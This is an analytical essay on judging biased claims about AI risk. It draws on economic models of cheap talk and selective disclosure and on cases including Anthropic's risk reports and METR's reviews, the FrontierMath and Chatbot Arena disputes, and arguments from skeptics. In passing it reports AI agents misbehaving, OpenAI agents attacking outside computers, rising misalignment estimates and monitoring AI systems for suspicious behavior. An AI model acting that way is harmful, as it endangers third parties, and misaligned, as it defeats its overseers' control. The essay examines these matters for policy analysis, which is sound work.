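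Suppose a model's danger lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely, and only an advocate knows the level. The official wants rules exactly as strict as the danger, so a danger of 50 calls for a strictness of 50. The advocate wants them 10 points stricter. Each is unhappy in proportion to the square of the distance between the actual strictness and the strictness they want, as in the textbook version in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024).

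Exact reports cannot work here. If the official took numbers at face value, the advocate would say 60 when the truth was 50. She would learn to subtract 10, he would start adding 20, and soon she could learn nothing from his numbers. But he can credibly say whether the danger is below or above 30. She then sets strictness at the average of the range he reports, which is 15 for "below" and 65 for "above". When the danger is exactly 30 he wants 40, which is halfway between the two, so he doesn't care which she picks. At any lower level he prefers 15 and at any higher level he prefers 65, so he has no reason to lie. With a bias this large, he cannot credibly report anything more precise.

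For a developer who always wants 10 points less than the official, the dividing line moves to 70. The advocate's "low" covers 30 points and his "high" covers 70, and the developer's ranges are the reverse. Both are more precise when their claim goes against their interest. If the bias reaches 25 points, the official learns nothing from either.

Crawford and Sobel show that this pattern is general, and that the speaker in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies. The listener does better as the two parties' preferences get closer, at least if they settle on the most informative way of communicating available to them. This suggests a kinder reading of the vague language executives and campaigners use about risk, since "serious" or "substantial" might be all that a person with a known bias can credibly say. To be believed about anything more exact, that person would have to show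 evidence.

### Why silence should count as bad news

When a speaker can't fake evidence, the concern is that they may hide it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the two extremes of a continuum. Many company claims about AI fall between them, since a lie may be exposed later and hurt the company.

Selective disclosure means reporting true results while withholding the unfavorable ones. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but may not misreport them. In this model, selective disclosure doesn't work at all on a buyer who understands the salesman's motives.

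To see why, imagine products graded from 1 to 10, in equal numbers. If no seller revealed a grade, buyers would assume the average, 5.5. Sellers with grades from 6 to 10 would then do better by revealing them. That leaves grades 1 to 5 unrevealed, with an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 reveal theirs too. The average then falls to 2, and the seller with a 3 reveals it. The seller with a 2 follows, leaving only the worst product. Buyers are therefore right to assume that a silent seller has the lowest grade, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". Because buyers assume this, almost no seller gains by keeping quiet.

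He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. This buyer is more like a senator with a 300-page risk report. The salesman reports as many of the most favorable facts as the buyer can take in, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the least favorable one reported. If a company highlights five of 40 safety tests, the reader should assume that the other 35 went no better than the worst of the five.

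The conclusion depends on assumptions that are often false for AI. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he acknowledges is extreme. Governments mostly don't know which tests a company has run, and outsiders can't verify a result on an AI model they can't use. Milgrom also assumes that disclosure has no downside, but publishing the details of a dangerous capability might help an attacker or a rival, so a company with nothing to be ashamed of may have good reason to keep quiet. The same doubt applies to redactions in evaluators' reports. Finally, he assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. A test showing that an AI model is superb at breaking into computers is bad news for a safety regulator but may be good news for an investor, so it isn't obvious what kind of result a silent company is hiding.

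Likelihood ratios show how much the first failure matters. Suppose that a company that has tested a model publishes 90% of reassuring results and 20% of alarming ones, and that the test is accurate. If the official knows the company ran the test, the probability of silence is 80% if the model is dangerous and 10% if it is safe. The likelihood ratio is 8, so silence raises her probability that the model is dangerous from 5% to about 30%. If there is an even chance that the company never ran the test, the probability of silence is 90% for a dangerous model and 55% for a safe one, and her probability rises to only about 8%. Requiring companies to announce their tests in advance would therefore make their silence much more informative, even if they never had to publish a result.

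People also often fail to draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which one player had private information and could disclose or withhold it before a second player acted. The first players disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected the second players to react, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many of the second players were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

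Even moderate trust stops the process Milgrom described. In the example with ten grades, suppose buyers treat a silent seller as a 4. Sellers with grades of 1, 2 and 3 then gain by saying nothing. Their true average is 2, so buyers overrate the silent products by two grades on average, even though no seller has lied. A shopper would correct this mistake after using the product, but a legislator who reads too little into a missing test result may never learn what the test found.

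### When opposed advocates bring out the truth

A single interested party can leave things out because nobody else has both the motive and the means to supply them. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies what happens when there are several. In the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, the full truth comes out if, whatever it is, at least one party wants it known. If the model is dangerous, the advocate will produce the proof, and if it's safe, the developer will. The official doesn't need to be especially suspicious, since someone will always correct a misleading omission.

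Hearing from parties with opposing interests helps even when none of them can prove their claims. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), a decision-maker hears two biased experts one after the other. Consulting the second expert never helps if both lean the same way, but it always helps if they lean in opposite directions. In that case, a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal can reveal everything the experts know.

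Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, add a reason for using partisans instead of one neutral investigator, which is that partisans have more incentive to search for evidence. Suppose a neutral investigator's reward depends on the decision, and she has found a good reason to restrict a model. If she then finds an equally good reason to leave it alone, the two cancel out and the government does nothing, just as if she had found neither. She therefore has little incentive to keep searching, whereas two advocates, each of whom profits only when his own side wins, will both continue.

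AI policy has plenty of opposed advocates, but they don't have equal access to the evidence. Safety advocates want dangers known and skeptics want exaggeration exposed, but the companies hold the internal test results that would prove either. The companies' interests also align on some questions. OpenAI and Anthropic are fierce rivals, yet both gain when investors believe that AI is improving quickly, so their agreement on that point is weaker evidence than agreement between opponents. The two sides also can't investigate equally thoroughly if one has vastly more money, computing power and staff. A legislature could fix part of this by letting a skeptic and a safety advocate examine the same internal results as the developer, under confidentiality protections, and then hearing all three.

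### Misleading people with true results

An interested party can also mislead with the truth without hiding evidence. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, studied a propagandist who does this only by passing on other people's published findings. They based the propagandist on the tobacco industry. In December 1953 the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed to fight science with science, and in 1954 the research committee they set up sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed the favorable studies.

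In the computer simulation, scientists compare an old treatment that works 50% of the time with a new one that works slightly more often, say 55%. They don't know whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, those who favor the new treatment test it on, say, ten patients and share the results with colleagues. Policymakers run no tests but listen to some of the scientists. They start out doubtful, on average giving the new treatment a 25% chance of being better. The propagandist sees every result and sends the policymakers only those that make the new treatment look worse. Nobody fakes results, and everyone updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

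Under many settings, the scientists become more than 99% sure of the truth while the policymakers become nearly certain of the opposite. Without the propagandist, the policymakers' beliefs lag only slightly behind the scientists'.

The propagandist relies on results that are misleading by chance. A treatment that works 55% of the time will succeed with fewer than five of ten patients in about 26% of studies, so roughly a quarter of honest studies that size point the wrong way. With 1,000 patients per study, fewer than one in a thousand would. Weatherall and colleagues find that large studies protect policymakers, and so does listening to more scientists. Having more scientists in the field often makes things worse if policymakers still listen to the same number, because the propagandist has more misleading results to choose from. A propagandist who pays for his own research does best to split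 it into very small studies. With 1,000 patients, he could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the failures.

The policymakers in this simulation are rather gullible. They treat the propagandist's selection as a fair sample, which Milgrom's buyer would never do, and they may count a result twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist became weaker but the results were otherwise similar. The people in the experiment by Jin and colleagues fell between these policymakers and Milgrom's buyer, withholding some trust but often not enough, and legislators probably do the same.

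Much of the public evidence about AI consists of small tests and single incidents, which suits this kind of propaganda. A campaigner can circulate every report of an agent misbehaving, a company can circulate every story of a task done brilliantly, and a skeptic can circulate every silly mistake, and all of these reports can be true. So many people use these systems that anyone who looks for an example will find one, whether such cases are common or rare. The example's likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. To learn anything from it, an official has to ask how many cases the person looked through and what happened in the rest.

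Well-meaning people can have a similar effect. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round, and the policymakers were slower to accept the truth. A committee that always invites one witness who thinks a model is dangerous and one who thinks it is safe risks the same effect if nobody tells its members how much of the evidence supports each side.

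## AI developers and their reasons to exaggerate or play down

An AI company addresses customers, investors, regulators, rivals and its own staff, often in the same week, and benefits when each believes something different. This sets it apart from the biased speakers in economists' models, who address one listener and always slant their claims in the same direction. The same company can therefore both hype its products and hide the dangers. An official who adjusts all of a developer's claims in the same direction will adjust some of them the wrong way.

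### One company, several audiences

Customers and investors pay more for capable models, so a developer gains from telling them its models are highly capable. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports, from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October for its stock market listing, that the company had about $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. Anthropic was already profitable, but it can meet commitments six times its cash only if customers keep buying more and investors keep expecting better models.

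Developers also have an incentive to understate a model's capabilities when a high score would trigger a safety rule. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's own set of rules for dangerous capabilities. According to the policy's web page, in early February 2026 the policy required an "affirmative case" once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic would have had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Judging a model to be just below the threshold avoids that work, and the people who make that judgment work for the company.

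Claiming that AI is very risky may also benefit a developer, if the claim leads legislators to pass rules that hurt its rivals more than the developer itself. The most disputed question about the companies' motives is whether this incentive explains the warnings of 2026.

Some statements reach both investors and legislators. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* describes a June 2026 report in which Anthropic announced that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its own codebase and warned that this path could leave people unable to control AI. An investor could read the report as good news, and a legislator as a reason to intervene.

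The prospectus is just as hard to classify. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlighted its warning to investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thought Anthropic played the danger down in the same filing, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and presented itself as much as possible as a normal company. He also took self-improving AI to be the core of the business plan. Both descriptions are fair. A company uses a prospectus both to warn investors and to sell them shares, and a sentence about accelerating research serves both purposes.

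Anthropic's legal form gives its managers some freedom to put safety before profit. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. It also describes a trust, made up of people with no financial stake in the company, that can elect a majority of the board. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The managers also still have to pay for computing power.

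### "Less than a factor of 2"

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering the period up to July 15. The report addressed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The answer was important because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, when one year brings as much progress as two would have at the earlier pace. For the threshold to be met, it must also be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to steepen further.

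In the public version of its report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also gave a private version to METR, the outside evaluator. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

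In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, and thought those models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR also found that the public version understated the acceleration. However, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

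The public wording, that the number was between 1 and 2, was true, since the number was 1.97. But a reader given only that range might reasonably guess 1.5 and think Anthropic was halfway to the threshold, when its own indicator had practically reached it. Nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two", which is just as short, would have been more informative.

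The phrase about the factor of 2 favored Anthropic, but it is harder to say whether the company chose it for that reason. Anthropic believed its estimate was more likely too high than too low, and most of the researchers who saw the evidence agreed with its verdict. The same report also included unwelcome news. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company determined to look safe would not have disclosed that. The phrase was a mild case of underclaiming, because it was true but less precise than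 Anthropic's evidence allowed, in the direction that suited the company.

Anthropic changed its position across three autumn versions of its prospectus, which Zinner compared. On October 26 it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after the fact. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 5 METR published its review and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which put the company's recent progress at about twice its earlier pace. On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It said that it based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

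One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card (the technical document released with a model) for its new Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. He found no separate public announcement of the decision.

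The November filing doesn't prove that the August wording was false, because three months had passed and Anthropic was now relying on a forecast. But the policy Zinner quotes counts a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed. With an indicator at 1.97 and AI doing more of the research every month, Anthropic would have had trouble explaining in August why it didn't expect the indicator to reach 2. Its best answer would have been that it was fairly confident factors other than AI explained the 2025 speed-up. METR's word for July, "plausible", therefore seems about right.

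The November statement was partly against Anthropic's interest. Meeting the threshold triggers plans to record critical development work, watch both staff and AI systems for suspicious behavior, and test models more systematically for misalignment. But news that its research is accelerating may please investors, so the admission is weaker evidence than one that only hurt the company. The statement is also harder to check than the August figure because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

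### A bad argument for a true conclusion

METR had already reviewed an earlier case, which Anthropic made in its *Risk Report* (2026) of February. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements in the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could.

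METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found several faults in the survey. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box, so the answers could not show that the chance was very low. The survey also opened with a statement to staff that it was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought both could nudge people toward low answers.

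Five of the 16 nevertheless gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify what they meant. Four then gave the lowest answer, and one never answered the question directly. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no, and it expected the company to correct the mistake. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But even a friendly follow-up is biased if it goes only to people with alarming answers, because it can only lower the number of such answers. Some of the other eleven might have raised their answers if Anthropic had followed up with them too.

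METR concluded that the evidence was inadequate but still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Details that Anthropic sent privately, including examples of the model's mistakes, also pointed toward lower risk. Publishing those details would have strengthened Anthropic's case, so a reader who assumed that every gap in the report hid bad news would have been wrong about these omissions.

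A bad argument may still have a true conclusion. Someone who saw only the survey could fairly say that Anthropic had not shown Opus 4.6 to be safe, but would have needed other evidence to say that it was dangerous. It would also be a mistake to trust the next survey because the last one reached the right conclusion. If every employee had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, Anthropic could have published the same summary. A good argument for safety relies on a test that would probably have had a different result if the model were dangerous.

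METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, but AI could still make research much faster while people chose its direction, and this might also be dangerous. By August, Anthropic and METR were trying to measure this partial acceleration.

### Paying for the test and picking the score

Developers have overclaimed capability as well, and two of the best-documented cases involve OpenAI and Meta.

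In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. The best models solved about 2% of them. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and it later emerged that OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. Epoch's leaders said their contract had kept them from disclosing the funding earlier, but admitted they should have pushed harder for openness. They also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

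The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the company had tested an earlier version of the model, probably with more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. But outsiders couldn't tell whether these differences or training on the answers explained the higher December score. By the end of 2025, several models had passed 25% in Epoch's own tests, and OpenAI now publishes machine-checked proofs of new theorems. So the announcement gave a fair idea of where AI was heading, though it overstated what customers could use at the time.

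Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta advertised a score that put its model Llama 4 Maverick second on the site's leaderboard. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version ranked far lower when the site tested it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) then found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. Several of these researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta, and the site's operators disputed parts of the paper.

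Testing many variants and publishing only the best score is selective disclosure, even though every score is real. It would inflate the result even if all the variants were equally good. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 such scores will be about 20 points too high on average.

The site's operators tightened their rules after the launch. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results had been "fudged a little bit". By then he had left to start his own AI company, so he was no longer protecting Meta and may have been glad to distance himself from it.

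### The argument that the warnings are a ploy

These cases fit the common suspicion that companies make their products look good. It takes more explaining to see why a company would tell the world that its product might kill everyone. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes three stories that cynics tell. In one, the warnings are advertising, because a machine that could wipe out humanity could surely handle your paperwork. In another, they distract people from harm that AI already does. The most popular story is regulatory capture, and its premises are worth separating:

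1. Public alarm about AI makes strict rules more likely.
2. Strict rules would cost the leading companies less than they cost their rivals.
3. The leading companies expect to gain more from those rules than the alarm costs them.
4. They would not sound the alarm without that expected gain.
5. Their warnings are therefore no evidence that AI is dangerous.

Alarm about AI may well make rules more likely, but the president called the danger a hoax, and by early December Congress had passed none. If the companies were raising alarm to bring about rules, they were not succeeding.

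Whether strict rules would hurt a large developer's rivals more than the developer itself depends on what the rules say. A ban on Chinese open-weight models or a low computing threshold would hurt rivals more, while a law that covers only the few largest developers would hurt those developers more. Anthropic's record in California shows how hard it is to infer motives from positions on such laws. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, objects that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed the far weaker SB 53. This suggests that Anthropic prefers light rules for itself, which is an ordinary business interest but doesn't fit well with the theory that it wants strict ones. The record is also less one-sided than Lansing suggests, because after the legislature amended SB 1047, Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits likely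 outweighed its costs.

Nobody outside the companies can calculate whether they can expect to gain more than they lose by raising alarm, but the losses are real. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The pause delays the product OpenAI most wants to sell, though the company may have had technical reasons to pause anyway.

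The argument depends mostly on the premise that the companies would not have issued warnings unless they stood to gain, and Alexander's replies mainly address that premise. If it is true, the warnings alone should not persuade an official, but the official would still have to explain the incidents that the companies were warning about.

### How well Alexander's replies hold up

Alexander first replies that experts without ties to big AI companies are just as worried as those who have them. He cites a 2024 survey in which Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Alexander says that most of these researchers were academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety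 research more priority.

This is strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the fear, but it doesn't show that academics are "just as worried". The figures he quotes don't break the answers down by employer. If 80% of the respondents were academics, then about 38% of them must have answered 10% or more for the total to reach half, even if every company researcher did. In that case many academics would be worried, but a much smaller share of them than of company researchers. A table of answers by employer would settle whether the two groups answered alike. People who worry about AI may also be more willing to fill in a survey about it, and academics can have company grants or hope for company jobs.

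Alexander also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning and both began warning the public in 2023. He says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but he also mentions that Hinton had just left Google, so Hinton belongs with the people who quit. Another who quit, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions when he resigned from Anthropic.

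Their warnings count as statements against interest, unlike a chief executive's. The list is still selective, because employees who leave without any worries rarely make the news. Alexander does include one person on the other side. LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 award, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. One case proves little, but owning part of an AI company can also give someone a reason to play down the risks.

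His second reply is that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, he worried about an arms race between developers and hoped to get them to cooperate, roughly what he proposed in September 2026. That same year, 2017, he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who presented a plan for a coalition of laboratories to OpenAI's executives. Hedley recalls that the company's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to the question "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" If Hedley's memory is accurate, at least one executive saw the safety plan as a distraction from making money.

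The early record makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fears to sell shares. It doesn't make his latest warning stronger evidence of danger, and in one respect it weakens that evidence, because someone who has warned about AI since 2013 might have done so again in 2026 whatever his company's models were like. A warning that would have come anyway has a likelihood ratio close to 1, which means it is little evidence either way. An official learns more from the change in Amodei's position. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, but he now wants the industry to slow down, and he attributes the change to specific events that other people can investigate.

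A sincere belief can be profitable too. Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, observed that both Baptists and bootleggers supported laws closing liquor stores on Sundays, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because they gained a day without legal competition. At an AI company, one person can have both kinds of motive. People who think AI will be extremely powerful are more likely to start AI companies and more likely to fear AI, so we should expect some founders to be frightened even if none of them has ever distorted the truth. Profit may then affect when they speak, how forcefully, and which remedy they recommend. Anthropic's conduct is consistent with both motives. It decided against releasing a strong internal model, according to Axios, but did not slow its development broadly. In its policy, it lists demanding safety measures for the whole industry but says "we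 cannot commit to following them unilaterally." A company might say this out of sincere concern that slowing down alone would only hand the lead to a less careful rival, or cynically, because asking for rules is easier than obeying them.

Alexander's third reply is that a corporate plot of this kind would be incredibly dumb. The reply has some merit, since warnings of extinction invite bans, frighten customers and help critics. But companies sometimes adopt foolish plans, and a plan's failure doesn't show that nobody had it. The reply also works only against a deliberate scheme, and an executive who sincerely believes a warning and notices that it impresses investors doesn't need one.

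### The criticism that needs no plot

The experts, analysts and former government evaluators interviewed by the Associated Press mostly made a more modest accusation than the one Alexander answers. They thought the companies were seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. In their view, the companies used Coxon's resignation to present themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed capital. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, which defends its sincerity but doesn't address the accusation that it wants to set the terms.

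The strongest form of the criticism is that developers control the agenda. A developer that has spent years studying loss of control will propose tests for it, run by evaluators the developer already knows. Even if the tests are good and everyone involved is honest, legislators will hear less about dangers that the company doesn't study or would rather not discuss. Shoker, the former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes this argument about AI weapons. Other examples in the same story are data centers' effects on the environment and AI-powered mass surveillance. Neither the survey nor Amodei's early record answers this criticism.

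There is some evidence against the claim that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, reported in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harm. But this may not hold for government, because committees have limited time for hearings and may have to choose between the two subjects. Testing Shoker's claim about government would require comparing how legislators spent their time before and after the companies' warnings. The hacking incidents, at least, were not forgotten, since Amodei made one of them a main reason for slowing down.

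Sacks, who blames the calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", also has a better argument than that slogan, which is that safety rules could protect the largest companies. Complying with the rules involves fixed costs, such as lawyers, audits, secure facilities and staff to write long reports. If these came to $20 million a year, they would take up 0.02% of revenue at a company with revenue of $100 billion, but 20% at a startup with $100 million. The effect would be the same even if every warning behind the rules were sincere. Venture capitalists like Sacks gain if legislators accept this argument, but anyone can check the arithmetic without trusting him.

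The argument matters for how to write a rule, but it doesn't settle how dangerous AI is. A legislator who finds both Sacks and Amodei persuasive could exempt small developers, tie the threshold to the current frontier so that it rises as models grow, and have people with no ties to the leading companies design the tests. If the leading companies then lost interest in regulation, that would be good evidence for Sacks's view of their motives.

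## The interests and records of skeptical academics and safety advocates

Legislators who distrust the AI companies can turn to skeptical academics and safety advocates, who usually have less money at stake than developers do. But many of these academics and advocates built their reputations on positions they took years ago, and their audiences expect to hear those positions again.

### What skeptics stand to gain

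The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had a bestseller in 2024 with *AI Snake Oil*. In April 2025 they published a long essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They classed AI with transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet, and rejected both utopian and dystopian views that treat it like a separate species. Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) called the essay the most influential thing either of them had done. They renamed their newsletter after it and planned a book for 2027, so it would be awkward for them to conclude that AI isn't normal.

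Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, argue in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that "AI" is mostly a marketing label and that chatbots produce plausible text without understanding it. Hanna works at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which started in 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and other donors. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, has argued since 1998 that neural networks fail on problems unlike their training data. He also writes books and a popular newsletter, and has a podcast.

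Skeptical academics and safety advocates don't form one camp. Watters (2026) rejected even the word "normal" in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a California State University series on AI in education.

The evidence that such interests bias skeptics' claims is patchy. It includes Bowman's finding that researchers cite old failures as current ones. The concern about Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is that it is hard to refute. They describe it as a framework for how AI and society affect each other, rather than a list of predicted impacts, and call it "a very weak claim", and a claim that weak is consistent with almost any news. On the other hand, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework is correct unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI beginning to improve itself recursively. He added that people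 should take that possibility seriously. He deserves some credit for naming what would refute his thesis while he is finishing a book about it.

In the skeptics' defense, a well-known computer scientist can usually earn far more by working at an AI company than by criticizing one. Marcus already held his opinion in 1998, so he clearly didn't adopt it to sell newsletters. But as with Amodei's early warnings, this shows that he is sincere without adding much evidence that he is right.

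### Ability and the speed of change

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the rise of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, gives the example of a legal research tool. Building a better language model is invention, using it to power the tool is innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. On this view, most of what generative AI has achieved so far is invention. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan points to a big gap between models and products and warns that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful.

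A skeptic can be badly wrong about what AI can do and still be right about how slowly society will change. If a chatbot proves a new theorem, that is evidence against the view that chatbots only recombine text, but it is little evidence against the claim that law firms will take years to reorganize. If a skeptic testifies that AI won't replace many workers this decade, a legislator should ask whether that is because the models can't do the work or because employers will be slow to use them. The legislator can check the first reason against benchmarks but needs adoption data to check the second.

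Slow diffusion is also more reassuring about jobs than about attacks, because replacing accountants requires thousands of firms to change how they work, while a hacker needs only one copy of a model. OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers before anyone had adopted them.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

Skeptics' favorite piece of evidence in 2025 was *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), published that June by six Apple researchers. It tested "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles with adjustable difficulty. Apple had no leading model of its own, so doubts about its rivals' models did it no harm.

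The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and fell to zero with a few more. Near that point their reasoning also got shorter, although they had plenty of room left for more. Giving them the solution procedure didn't help. In a puzzle called River Crossing, where pairs of people must cross in a small boat under certain rules, models mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

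Commentators soon dropped the word "may". Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, tied the result to his own work since 1998 and wrote that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching artificial general intelligence "seem truly remote". He conceded that many people also fail with eight disks, but replied that we invented computers precisely because people make such mistakes. The independent developer Simon Willison thought the paper got far more attention than it deserved, because its title appealed to people who already considered language models overhyped junk.

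The reply that spread fastest was Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Did Apple researchers overstate "The Illusion of Thinking" in reasoning models* (2025) identifies Alex Lawsen as an employee of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, so he had a possible interest too. Claude Opus did most of the writing. Lawsen made three main objections:

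- Long solutions risked running into the limit on how much text a model can produce.
- River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so Apple had marked models wrong for failing impossible puzzles.
- Models could write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, though he admitted to running too few trials for a firm result.

The Decoder reported that Lawsen then said he had meant the paper as a joke and that it was full of errors. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, treated this as settling the matter and said that Apple's paper still looked "basically correct". But Lawsen's objection that some River Crossing puzzles were impossible was right regardless of his intent, and anyone can check the mathematics. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases in a revised version of Apple's paper, along with the Tower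 of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks.

The objection about length had a good answer. By Lawsen's own corrected estimate, the models had room to write out the moves for a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 12 disks, yet their performance collapsed at seven or eight. With eight disks, the first wrong move came after about 40 of the 255 required.

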